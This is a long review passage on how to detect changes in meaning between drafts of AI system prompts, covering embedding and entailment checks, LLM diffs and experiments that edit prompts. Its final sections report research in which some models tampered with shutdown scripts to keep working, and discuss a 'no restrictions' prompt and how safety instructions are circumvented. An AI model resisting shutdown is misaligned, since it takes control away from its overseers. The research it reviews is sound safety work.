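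A *sentence embedding* represents a whole text as a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) describes a widely used method. A language model produces a vector for each word, and the program averages these to get one vector per sentence. The researchers trained the model on about a million sentence pairs that people had labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, using the two sentence vectors and the difference between them to predict the label. After training, the cosine of two sentence vectors serves as their similarity score.

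Sentence embeddings became popular for their speed. BERT took about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, because it had to process the two sentences in every possible pair together. With sentence embeddings, the same search took about five seconds. A company comparing two drafts of one prompt has only one pair to process, so it gains little from this speed.

### Reversed instructions with high scores

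Sentence embeddings often place a statement close to its denial. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a strong embedding model, to compare "Global warming is real" with several other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" had a similarity score of 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes a similar example, a long sentence about government grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

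The most relevant test for instructions is in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026). Frias examined a component in a working AI system that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original and raises an alarm when the cosine falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. The lowest cosine among them was 0.83. When "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became "Administer the study drug", the cosine was 0.96.

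A stricter cutoff would not have fixed the check, because the 15 faithful rewrites in the test scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even when Frias chose the cutoff already knowing the right answers, the check was right at most 58% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of rewrite.

On a separately written set of rewrites, the AUC was 0.44 for negated instructions, a little below guessing, 0.13 for changes from "must" to "should", and 0.07 for changed quantities. The last two values mean that the score nearly always rated the altered instruction as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite was. Like the change from "must" to "should", Edit D changes the strength of an instruction, but it makes the line stronger.

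Frias traces this to how people write. Writers usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction, but replace nearly every word to restate it faithfully. In his examples, reversals had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements averaged about 0.06. In all 180 direct comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did.

Frias argues that some embeddings do contain information about negation. He also built a set in which reversals and paraphrases had the same word overlap, and the best two of nine embedding setups told them apart with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. Differences in wording still change the score much more than a reversal does. The best cutoff also shifted with the amount of overlap, so no single cutoff worked well for both light and heavy edits.

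These sets are small, with 10 pairs for each combination of conditions, and they cover only one person's labels and one deployed system. They show that such a check can fail completely, which is enough reason not to trust a check that hasn't been tested. They don't show how often checks in other products fail.

Numbers cause similar trouble. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, 20% and 5%. The correct answer should lie closer to the question. The models placed it closer 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did best on decimals such as 0.8 and were at chance on four-digit whole numbers. This task differs from comparing two drafts, but the result suggests that an embedding would be a poor way to detect a refund limit changed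 from $1,500 to $5,100.

Changes in meaning are even harder to detect in longer texts. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with "fuzzed" ones, which were altered in ways that should preserve their meaning, and found that the two were harder to tell apart in longer sentences. A one-word change to a system prompt of several thousand words would not be expected to shift its embedding noticeably.

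Some researchers have proposed fixing this with better training. Truong and colleagues had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences and retrained MPNet on them. The score for the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On a search benchmark built around negation, where guessing gets 25%, accuracy rose from 8% to 41%. But the score for ordinary search tasks dropped from 43 to 36. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports a similar trade-off.

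This kind of retraining may not suit instructions. Truong and colleagues trained their model to treat "I will probably go to school" as close in meaning to "I will go to school", which is reasonable for statements of fact. In instructions, however, softer wording is often the change a reviewer most needs to catch, and a model trained this way might score "must" and "should" as even more alike.

Benchmarks for embeddings can also reward sensitivity to how much text changed rather than how much the meaning changed. *SAGE* (2025) tests whether a similarity score falls steadily as someone inserts more dummy text into a document or removes more words from it. Its intended uses include document version control and compliance tracking, but a metric could pass this test perfectly even if its score barely changes when someone deletes a "not".

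### Checking whether each text implies the other

An *entailment model* takes two texts and classifies how the first relates to the second. Text 1 *entails* text 2 if text 2 must be true whenever text 1 is, and *contradicts* it if they can't both be true. Otherwise the relationship is neutral. Running the model in both directions tests whether the texts mean the same thing, and they count as equivalent only if each entails the other.

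The direction matters because many edits make a text broader or narrower. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but in another of Wahle's examples, someone who dislikes chihuahuas may still like dogs in general. A similarity score of 0.9 doesn't show which text is broader, because the score is the same in both directions.

For instructions, the logic of obligation and permission supplies the right answers. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) writes "one may do *A*" as P*A* and "one must do *A*" as O*A*. It then relates them through negation: ¬P*A*, "not permitted to do *A*", is equivalent to O¬*A*, "obliged not to do *A*". A good entailment check should treat the four courier edits as follows:

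- **Edit A** has the same words as the base line, so each entails the other.
- **Edit B** contradicts the base line. "May not share" here means ¬P*A*, a ban. Read as P¬*A*, "permitted not to share", it would be compatible with the base line, and a check could go wrong by taking it that way.
- **Edit C** follows from the base line, since a courier with whom the assistant may share the address can be given it. The reverse holds only if the assistant is the one who gives it. A strict check would return neutral in that direction, and a lenient one would call the sentences equivalent.
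- **Edit D** entails the base line, because whatever someone should do, they may do. The base line doesn't entail D, so the edit has made the instruction stronger.

This sorts the texts much better than any of the similarity scores did. It marks B as a reversal, D as a change of strength, and C as questionable because the giver is missing, which a careful lawyer would also question.

Entailment models don't reliably return these answers, though. Frias tried one as a replacement for the embedding check. Its AUC was 0.83 on one set of rewrites but only 0.53, close to chance, on the set that a separate session wrote. A team that tested it only on its own examples would have thought it worked. The second set was small, and the plausible range for the AUC was 0.36 to 0.71, so the result is weak evidence of how good the best entailment models are.

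Even a perfect entailment check would not detect a change in layout or tone. *The Deontic Gap* notes that "must" often carries a formal or institutional tone, while "need to" is common in instructional texts, where it presents the necessity as part of a task. Swapping one for the other changes the register but keeps the obligation, so an entailment model should classify the two versions as equivalent. That result would show that they mean the same thing to a reader, but not that an assistant would respond to both in the same way.

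Long documents should be split up first, because entailment models work best on single statements. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a system that compares a contract with its template by splitting the template into key concepts and using a language model to check whether the contract entails each one. A company could likewise check whether its new prompt entails each instruction in the old one, then check the reverse to catch additions.

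### Asking a language model for the differences

A more flexible approach is to give a language model both versions and ask it to list every difference in meaning. The model returns sentences rather than a score. For edit B, it might write "the old version permits sharing the address and the new one forbids it", which a reviewer can act on immediately. The method has no formula beyond the request, so the result depends on the model and the wording of the request.

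*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and Moore, 2025) tested whether models could name the pieces removed from a document when given both the original and the shortened copy. The documents were number sequences, poems and proposed code changes. The models struggled, although they were very good at the opposite task of finding surprising inserted text. The researchers suggest that the *attention* mechanism, through which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, has nothing to attend to where text is missing.

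In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted 10 kinds of flaws in contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered documents. Leading models of the time also often missed subtle changes in legal wording, and had even more trouble explaining why a flaw mattered in law. Models have improved a great deal since, so neither study is a good guide to the error rate a company would see today.

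Models used as judges to score similarity directly also vary. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) made single controlled changes to documents and concluded that each version of a judging model must be characterized separately. It didn't test changes to quantifiers, such as "all" to "some", or to times, both of which are common in system prompts.

A team can easily work around the model's weakness with deletions by first running an ordinary diff, which finds every deleted word, and then asking the model how each marked change affects the meaning. The answer is still one model's interpretation, and the assistant that receives the prompt may interpret the text differently.

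### Marking the words that differ

A single score for a long prompt gives a reviewer no idea where to look, and a diff highlights harmless rewording along with everything else. Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, tried to get the best of both by scoring each word for how much it contributes to a difference in meaning. They compared three methods:

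- **Alignment** looks for the closest match to each word in the other text. The score for word *a* is 1 − max cos(*a*, *b*) over all words *b* in the other text, so a word with no good counterpart scores high.
- **Deletion** removes a word and measures how much more similar the two texts become. If taking a word out brings the texts closer, that word was part of the difference.
- **Prediction** hides a word and has a language model guess it, once with the other document available and once without. If the other document doesn't help, it probably doesn't contain that information.

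Alignment is BERTScore without the final averaging. Skipping the average helps here because it keeps a one-word change visible. In edit B, "not" has no close counterpart in the base line, so it should show up as a poor match however long the prompt is.

The researchers compared the scores with labels derived from human annotations, using a correlation scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement. On pairs of English sentences, alignment reached 64, prediction 51 and deletion 30. Alignment held up fairly well on a harder task, reaching 57 when half the sentence pairs were paraphrases and the sentences were joined into short documents and shuffled. It fell to 34 when one document was in another language.

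Some differences can't be traced to particular words. In the pair about flights between New York and Florida, every word has a perfect counterpart and only the order has changed. Vamvas and Sennrich say it is unclear which words should be highlighted in such a case.

Those documents were artificial, made of unrelated headlines and captions. In *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) instead collected 224 real pages, available in English, German, French and Italian, from Swiss government websites. The versions differed because of translation choices and missed updates. One German page had a paragraph on locating emergency calls that the English page lacked. Student annotators marked the differences and rated their size.

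Every method did far worse on the real pages. A version of GPT-4o-mini that the researchers trained for the task scored about 80 on the artificial documents and between 1 and 5 on the real ones. The simple alignment approach scored highest on the real pages, at about 26. Human annotators' agreement with each other was only 44 to 65, so part of the difficulty is in the task itself.

Comparing two drafts in one language is easier than the study's task, and the language models it tested (GPT-4o and its contemporaries) are now old. The models also had to return exactly one label per word and sometimes failed to on long pages, so their low scores partly reflect formatting errors. The sharp drop in performance from artificial to real documents matters more for prompt review, because it suggests that a tool that does well on tidy example sentences may do badly on a real prompt.

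### When a word changes its meaning

*Lexical semantic change detection* sounds like the right tool for this job, because it measures changes in meaning. But it tracks how the meaning of one word drifts across large bodies of text, usually from different periods. A researcher might collect hundreds of uses of "broadcast" from the 1850s and hundreds more from the 1950s, and have a language model turn each use into a vector. One common measure is then the average distance between an old use and a new one:

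change(*w*) = (1 / |*U*||*V*|) Σ Σ (1 − cos(*u*, *v*))

where *U* holds the vectors of the old uses and *V* those of the new ones. "Broadcast" should score high, because it described scattering seed before it described radio.

Such a method is almost useless for comparing two drafts of a prompt, because each draft uses any given word only a few times and the words don't change meaning between drafts. "May" means the same in the base line as in edit B, which reverses the rule by adding a different word.

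The method suits the opposite situation, in which the text stays the same while the meanings of its words change. If a company left a constitution untouched for ten years, a word such as "agent" could acquire a new everyday sense. A model trained on recent writing might read an old sentence in a way its writers never intended. Because there would be only one draft, comparing drafts could not reveal the problem.

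### Similarity among real system prompts

Patsakis and colleagues applied several of these metrics to their collection of 407 system prompts. For pairwise comparisons, they chose 95 representative prompts, the longest for each combination of vendor and product type. They measured copied wording with Jaccard overlap on five-word sequences. To compare meaning, they split each prompt into 256-token chunks, computed an embedding for each chunk with the small model MiniLM, and averaged the embeddings.

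The two measures were only weakly correlated, at 0.175 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in copied wording therefore account for only about 3% of the variation in embedding similarity. The prompts for Devin and Amp both describe a coding agent that edits files and runs commands, but in different words. Their embedding similarity was 0.915, while their word overlap was 0.014. By contrast, the prompt for RooCode, a coding agent built from the open-source product Cline, shares 54% of its five-word sequences with Cline's prompt.

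A team that reports the "similarity" of two prompts therefore has to say which kind of similarity it means. But the 0.175 figure comes from pairs of separate prompts, mostly from different companies. Two successive drafts of the same prompt would usually score close to 1 on both measures, and the study doesn't report how well the measures agree within that narrow range.

The researchers also built a measure of layout, which none of the word-based metrics capture. They stripped out the natural language and compared the remaining structure of headings, lists, tags and code blocks. Layout similarity barely correlated with either of the other measures (0.14 and 0.04). Such a measure would register edit A, the added bullet point, which every metric in the table above scored as no change.

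High overlap can also hide a difference that matters to the metric's user. When Patsakis and colleagues searched for duplicate files, they found that prompts Anthropic released on the same day for its Opus and Sonnet models could have an overlap of 0.97. They had to add a rule based on file names to stop their software from merging these prompts.

For changes over time, they counted the words added or removed in each release. The official Claude Sonnet prompt averaged 1,319 such words per release but grew by only 362 on average, so much of the change was replacement. The prompt for the larger Opus model was similar, with an average of 1,424 words added or removed and growth of 585. The software counted each replaced word twice, once as a removal and once as an addition, so edit D would count as two words and edit B, the ban, as one.

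Such totals show how much text a reviewer has to read, but a release that rewords ten paragraphs and one that reverses ten rules could have the same total. Patsakis and colleagues acknowledge that a single sentence can be decisive, but they never ran the models to see which differences affected behavior.

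## Experiments that edit a prompt and watch the model

Unlike Patsakis and colleagues, many researchers have kept the model and the task fixed, changed only the wording of the prompt, and compared what the model did. In these experiments, models sometimes change their answers when an edit keeps the prompt's meaning, and sometimes behave as before when an edit changes what the prompt asks for. The first problem is better known, and researchers disagree about how much of it is real.

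### Formatting and a 76-point gap

In the often-cited paper *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The prompts were *few-shot*, meaning they showed the model a few worked examples before the question. Bigger models, more examples and extra training on following instructions did not remove the effect.

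A format that worked well on one model tended only weakly to work well on another, so a team could not count on reusing a good format with its next model.

The 76 points are a maximum, and the model is now more than three years old. The result proves that layout can matter a great deal, but it doesn't measure how much one bullet point, as in edit A, would change a current assistant's behavior.

### When the scoring is at fault

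*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. One common shortcut searches the model's output for a fixed pattern and marks the answer wrong if the pattern is missing. Another, used on multiple-choice tests, doesn't have the model write an answer. It computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Under either method, a new prompt template can lower a model's score even when the model can still answer correctly.

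Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. They scored the answers both with the usual shortcuts and with a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when scored with the shortcut. The standard deviation was 28 points with the shortcut and half a point with the judge.

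The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are evidence against the possibility that a lenient judge hid real differences. The usual scoring program for MATH already recognizes equivalent expressions, and the templates made little difference under either scoring method.

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) give a separate reason to distrust probability-based scores. They trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both could learn the same facts. On an easier set of science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3% under probability scoring. When the models had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The problem was the wording of the answer options, so this result supports the general suspicion about scoring more than the specific claim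 about templates.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The paper presents the results as further evidence of stability, but they are less reassuring for someone who edits prompts, because only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did.

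Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how both findings can be true. Its average accuracy barely changed across twelve templates because gains on some questions canceled out losses on others, but on 14% of the sampled questions, at least one template changed whether its answer was right. A single edit would flip fewer answers, because twelve templates give each answer more chances to change and some of the changes may be the run-to-run noise that occurs even at temperature 0. Even so, a steady average can't establish that an edit is cosmetic, because a cosmetic edit has to keep the model's behavior within tolerance on every input that matters.

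Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured the variation that average scores hide. Across four models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, meaning that a phrasing helped on some examples and hurt on others. On two of the tasks, the share was above 70%. Few phrasings were consistently best or worst. Sadrieh also nearly halved the variability in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy, by changing how training combined what the models learned from different phrasings, so sensitivity to phrasing isn't a fixed property of language models.

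Hua and colleagues are probably right that earlier work exaggerated how much templates change average scores and rankings. That matters most to people who compare models. A company that edits a prompt cares about particular requests, and Hua and colleagues' own data show that results on individual requests change a lot between templates.

### Paraphrase tests that still find drops

Some later paraphrase tests have found drops in accuracy, but they differ a lot in how well they rule out other explanations. In Navarro Carranza's *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models of about 7 billion parameters were tested, and each answered science questions that the other had reworded. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. The software rejected paraphrases that were empty, too short or identical to the original, but it did not check their meaning. A manual inspection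 found that some had added information or dropped it, and missing information makes a question harder regardless of wording. The models also had to answer with a single letter in a rigid format, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop the wording caused.

Results on very small models vary widely. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.913 on one task under one wording and 0.551 under a neutral rewording. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a model of similar size with five paraphrased system prompts and found that its accuracy on math problems changed only modestly.

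Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, *Brittlebench*, which includes two commercial models. They altered the prompts of standard benchmarks in several ways, including typos, stray characters around the prompt and paraphrases by GPT-4o. A language model checked samples of the altered prompts and judged that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The table gives the loss in accuracy under the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

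| Model | Typos and other word-level noise | Stray characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing a question changes far more of its text than a few typos do, but it hurt all of these models less. Only GPT-5, which ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost more than about a point when questions were paraphrased. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made some questions easier by using more standard language. Stray quotation marks and blank lines hurt the smallest model in the table badly and the two commercial models much less, which is mildly reassuring about edit A.

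The study also separates hard questions from unstable ones. Let *Y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The total variance of *Y* then splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var over questions (average of *Y* over wordings) + average over questions (variance of *Y* over wordings)

The first part is large when some questions are hard under any wording. The second is large when the model gets the same question right under one wording and wrong under another. Wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variance for the two commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones. But Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat these shares as upper bounds that include ordinary run-to-run variation. Some of the losses may also have occurred because the model didn't output a letter in the expected form.

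*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a more careful paraphrase check. Models faced dilemmas about what to protect, such as a watercolor or a spaniel in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Two judges had to accept each paraphrase on every criterion, and each model then answered it four times. Across 262 pairs of prompts, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living subject first. These choices are closer to what a system prompt governs than exam accuracy is. The researchers compared overall rates, which could hide changes that cancel out, and they caution that other rewordings might have an effect.

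For strong recent models, a careful paraphrase usually changes average results little, though individual answers can still change. Before attributing a change in behavior to an edit, a tester needs to know the model's paraphrase baseline, which is how much harmless rewording changes the same model's behavior.

Wording can also push answers in a particular direction without changing the task. In one experiment from *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, three small models labeled pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Some prompts emphasized looking for support and others looking for conflict, and the labels for the same pairs shifted with the emphasis. A reviewer could easily approve such an edit as a mere rewording, since every version uses the same three labels.

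### Edits that should have changed the answer

A model that never reacted to rewording would do perfectly on every test so far, even if it also failed to react when someone inserted "not". Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for this opposite problem. They took 50 programming exercises from LeetCode, a website where people practice for job interviews, and had six leading models of the time write code for altered versions. They made three kinds of edits, each in up to ten cumulative steps:

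- **Deletion** removed 10% of the remaining words at each step.
- **Jargon** replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical one, such as "characters" with "phonemes".
- **Flips** changed one pivotal word, such as "max" to "min".

They then ran all 11,853 programs on the tests for the original exercise. They also repeated the experiment with the function's name hidden, because in LeetCode exercises the name often describes the task.

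| Edit | Passed the original tests, name visible | Passed, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flips | 46% | 34% |

Passing the old tests means something different in each row. After a deletion, it means the model worked out the original task from what was left, which may be what the user wanted. After a flip, it suggests the model solved the old exercise even though the prompt described a new one. Only 54% of the programs failed the old tests after a flip, and Ismailov and Asanova count these programs as having reacted to the change.

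Ten deletions that each remove a tenth of the remaining text leave about 35% of the prompt (0.9¹⁰). The paper therefore overstates the loss when it describes models as passing with 90% of the prompt gone. The models also failed between 8% and 15% of the exercises before any edit, so 85% is close to their normal success rate.

The biggest weakness is that Ismailov and Asanova graded every answer on the original tests, a limitation they acknowledge. A program that fails those tests may solve the altered exercise correctly, or it may just contain a bug. Since models fail some exercises anyway, the 54% overstates how often they responded to the flip. Some edits may also have left the correct output on those tests unchanged, so a program could pass them and still be right. Ismailov and Asanova asked Claude Sonnet 4 to make each flip "subtle and non-obvious", so many were probably less clear than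 changing "max" to "min". New tests for each altered exercise would have shown which programs solved it.

The 54% is also an average over prompts with one to ten flips. For most models, fewer than 30% of programs still passed by the tenth flip, so the reaction to the first flip was presumably weaker than the average.

Even so, hiding a single name cut the pass rate by 10 to 20 points, most likely because the models were relying on it to recall a familiar solution. LeetCode exercises and their answers are all over the internet, and the models had very likely seen them in training. This makes the experiment a severe test of whether a small edit can change a model's behavior. A parcel company's rule about addresses has no famous solution to compete with, so edit B, the ban, should change behavior more easily than a flipped word did here. An instruction that goes against a strong habit, such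 as telling an assistant never to apologize, is closer to the LeetCode case.

Models that reason before answering did no better. They kept to the original solution 4 points more often than other models after jargon edits, and about as often after flips. Their written explanations changed noticeably as the jargon accumulated, but more than half of the most altered explanations came with code that still passed the original tests. An editor who sees the new term in a model's explanation therefore learns little about whether the edit worked.

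### Which measurements went with a reaction

Ismailov and Asanova also checked whether anything measurable about an edit went with the model's reaction. They computed nine features for each altered prompt and compared the programs that failed the original tests with those that passed. The comparison uses *Cohen's d*:

*d* = (average among failures − average among passes) / standard deviation

A positive *d* means the feature was larger when the model's solution changed. One figure caption in the paper reverses the signs, but the discussion of the results fits this interpretation.

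One of the features is a composite score of how far the meaning moved:

Δ = 0.40*E* + 0.60(1 − *F*) + 0.40*C* + 0.70*S*

Here *E* is a distance between the sentence vectors of the two prompts, *F* is their BERTScore, *C* is an entailment model's probability that the two do not agree, and *S* is the average distance between the embeddings of matching stretches of text. Together, these combine most of the ways to measure meaning that a team might otherwise try one at a time.

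The features that went with a reaction depended on the kind of edit:

- For **deletions**, the amount of lost text mattered most, with *d* around 0.30.
- For **jargon**, the composite was the strongest predictor, but in the wrong direction, with *d* at −0.61. The larger the measured shift in meaning, the more likely the model was to write the original solution.
- For **flips**, the composite was again negative, at −0.40, while the share of content words lost and the distance between the prompts' embeddings were both positive.

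A team that reviewed only the edits with the highest composite scores would have seen the jargon edits that the models reacted to least. For flips, two measures of meaning gave opposite signals about the same edits. Ismailov and Asanova suggest that models fall back on the familiar task when the jargon becomes too strange. That would explain the reversal, but the experiment doesn't test it.

These associations are modest. At a *d* of 0.30 the two groups overlap heavily, and the thousands of programs are not independent evidence because they were written for the same 50 exercises. The grading problem also applies here. When a model fails after half the prompt is removed, it probably could no longer identify the task, so the failure is weak evidence of a reaction to the edit itself. The analysis is stronger evidence against a universal predictor than for any particular one.

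### One entry in a table, a different score

Exam questions and coding exercises are short, but companies assemble system prompts from many parts, often written by different people. Headings separate the parts for a human reader, but the model's attention mechanism isn't limited to one section at a time, so an instruction could have effects outside its own section. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) tested whether editing one part of a prompt changes behavior that another part governs.

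One experiment used an open-source agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that rates how well a candidate fits a job. The agent scored 12 job descriptions three times under each of four prompts, for 144 trials. The experiment focused on the agent's score for the match between the candidate's background and the job, on a scale from 1 to 5. This score averaged 2.72 under the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
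|---|---|---|
| 200 lines about evaluating recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| One irrelevant entry in a shared table of categories | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| New heading levels, emoji and section order | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Only the extra table entry had a detectable effect. It raised the score for eight of the 12 jobs but changed none of the agent's recommendations. Two hundred lines about recipes had no measurable effect, so here too the amount of added text was a poor predictor of its effect.

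Lin and Liu call this interference between unrelated modules, but they chose this score because it depends most directly on the table they edited. So the result is better evidence that adding a supposedly irrelevant category to the table can change the score than that distant parts of a prompt affect each other. It comes from one agent, one model and 12 jobs, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

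The formatting test is also weak evidence that layout has no effect. Its interval extends to −0.25, so the new layout could have had a larger effect than the table entry did, and 12 jobs were too few to detect it.

A check that looked only at final recommendations would have passed all three edits, but the edits could still change the order of candidates at a company that ranks them by score.

### Persona lines and safety lines inside a model

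Some instructions alter a model's internal processing much more than others. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal processing of 17 open models with and without a system prompt. Usama and Chang wrote 20 short prompts in five categories and paired each with 100 general queries.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers. Usama and Chang put the numbers from one layer into a table *X* for the run without a system prompt and a table *Y* for the run with one, with a row per token and each column shifted to average zero. They compared the two with a measure called *centered kernel alignment*:

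CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The double bars stand for the overall size of a table. The result is 1 when the tokens relate to one another in the same way in both runs, and 0 when the two patterns have nothing in common. Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if the average fell below 0.95. The average was 0.997 when they compared runs under identical prompts.

Persona prompts, such as one for a Shakespearean actor, altered 50% of the layers on average. Instructions about format altered 45%, and instructions restricting the model to a subject area altered 26%. Safety instructions altered only 7%, about the same as near-empty prompts at 5%. The safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts, so length doesn't explain the gap. The gap was just as clear in LLaMA-3.1-70B, a large model, where persona prompts altered 82% of the layers and safety prompts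 9%.

The altered layers seem to affect the output. In 16 of the 17 models, overwriting the most altered layers with values from the run without a system prompt changed the output more than overwriting the least altered ones. However, the test covered only ten coding questions per model and measured how much of each answer looked like code.

Usama and Chang conclude that safety instructions act only superficially, and they offer this as an explanation for why users can so often get around them. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because its queries were about facts, reasoning and creative writing. A good instruction to refuse dangerous requests should have very little effect on harmless ones, such as a request for a poem. The experiment would need to include harmful requests to show whether the instruction works when it applies.

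They also report that safety instructions and a prompt telling the model that it has no restrictions have nearly identical profiles across the layers, with a correlation of 0.997. But the profiles record only the size of each layer's change, not its direction, so two opposite instructions could change the layers by the same amounts in opposite directions and produce the same profile.

The behavioral evidence is also weak. Models with more altered layers gave more varied answers across the 20 prompts (rank correlation 0.76). But the researchers measured variety by how much wording the answers shared, and a persona changes the wording of every answer by design. A safety instruction might change only one word, from "yes" to "no", and this measure could understate that change even if it is the only one that matters.

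When someone edits the persona in a system prompt, the effect is likely to show up in almost any conversation, so a few ordinary test messages may reveal it. Those same messages may miss the effect of editing a safety line, which may appear only in responses to the requests that line covers.

### Wording that permits a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some leading models interfered with attempts to shut them down. In the experiment, each model worked through a few simple math problems by typing commands into a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. The model could ask anyway and leave the task unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown script and keep working.

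In some of its tests, Palisade told the model in the prompt that it might get a shutdown message and asked it to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", as quoted in a write-up of a small replication from BlueDot, an AI safety training organization. OpenAI's o4-mini still tampered with the shutdown in 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. Palisade also found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

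Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept something that would make finishing impossible, with no clear way to rank the two instructions. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version of the prompt 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to ask for the next problem, so a run in which it first tried to save its work counted as a failure.

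| Instruction about shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |

Compliance stayed at 100% when the prompt added that the shutdown would wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it. It was also 100% when the shutdown came after the model had finished the problems and so no longer conflicted with the task. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each under the clarified prompts. In BlueDot's replication, which used Palisade's code and looser measure that counts only tampering, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs under the original wording and in none of 100 under the clarified wording.

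Part of the jump from 84% to 100% came from a change unrelated to priorities: the new prompt also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem. Gemini had sometimes stopped typing commands, apparently to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure counted that as resistance. Because the new prompt made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

For most human readers, "even if you have not completed the task" already settles which instruction comes first, so a lawyer would probably call the new wording a clarification. Under the behavioral definition, it was a substantive edit, and a large one for o4-mini. Palisade's own clarified wordings, which stated the same priority, reduced the resistance but did not end it. When the Google DeepMind team ran those wordings in its own test, they again worked less well than the team's wording.

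These results don't show that the best wording is safe everywhere. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 100 runs with a rate of up to about 3%. Gemini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, so it could behave differently in a realistic setting. The models date from 2025, so a company that relies on such wording would have to retest it on newer ones.

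A researcher on the Palisade side later said that he and Nanda both attributed the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general wish to survive. The two sides agreed less on how reassuring the fix was. If a sentence in the prompt can reliably put one instruction above another, developers have a simple way to limit what a model does. The objection is that the sentence covers only the conflict it names. A model that works out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing could work out the same about other obstacles, and the prompt would have to anticipate each one.

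## Edits to the constitutions used in training

Unlike an edit to a system prompt, an edit to a constitution reaches a model only through training, which can weaken or amplify the effect of a small change.

### How a sentence becomes training data

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original method, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI:

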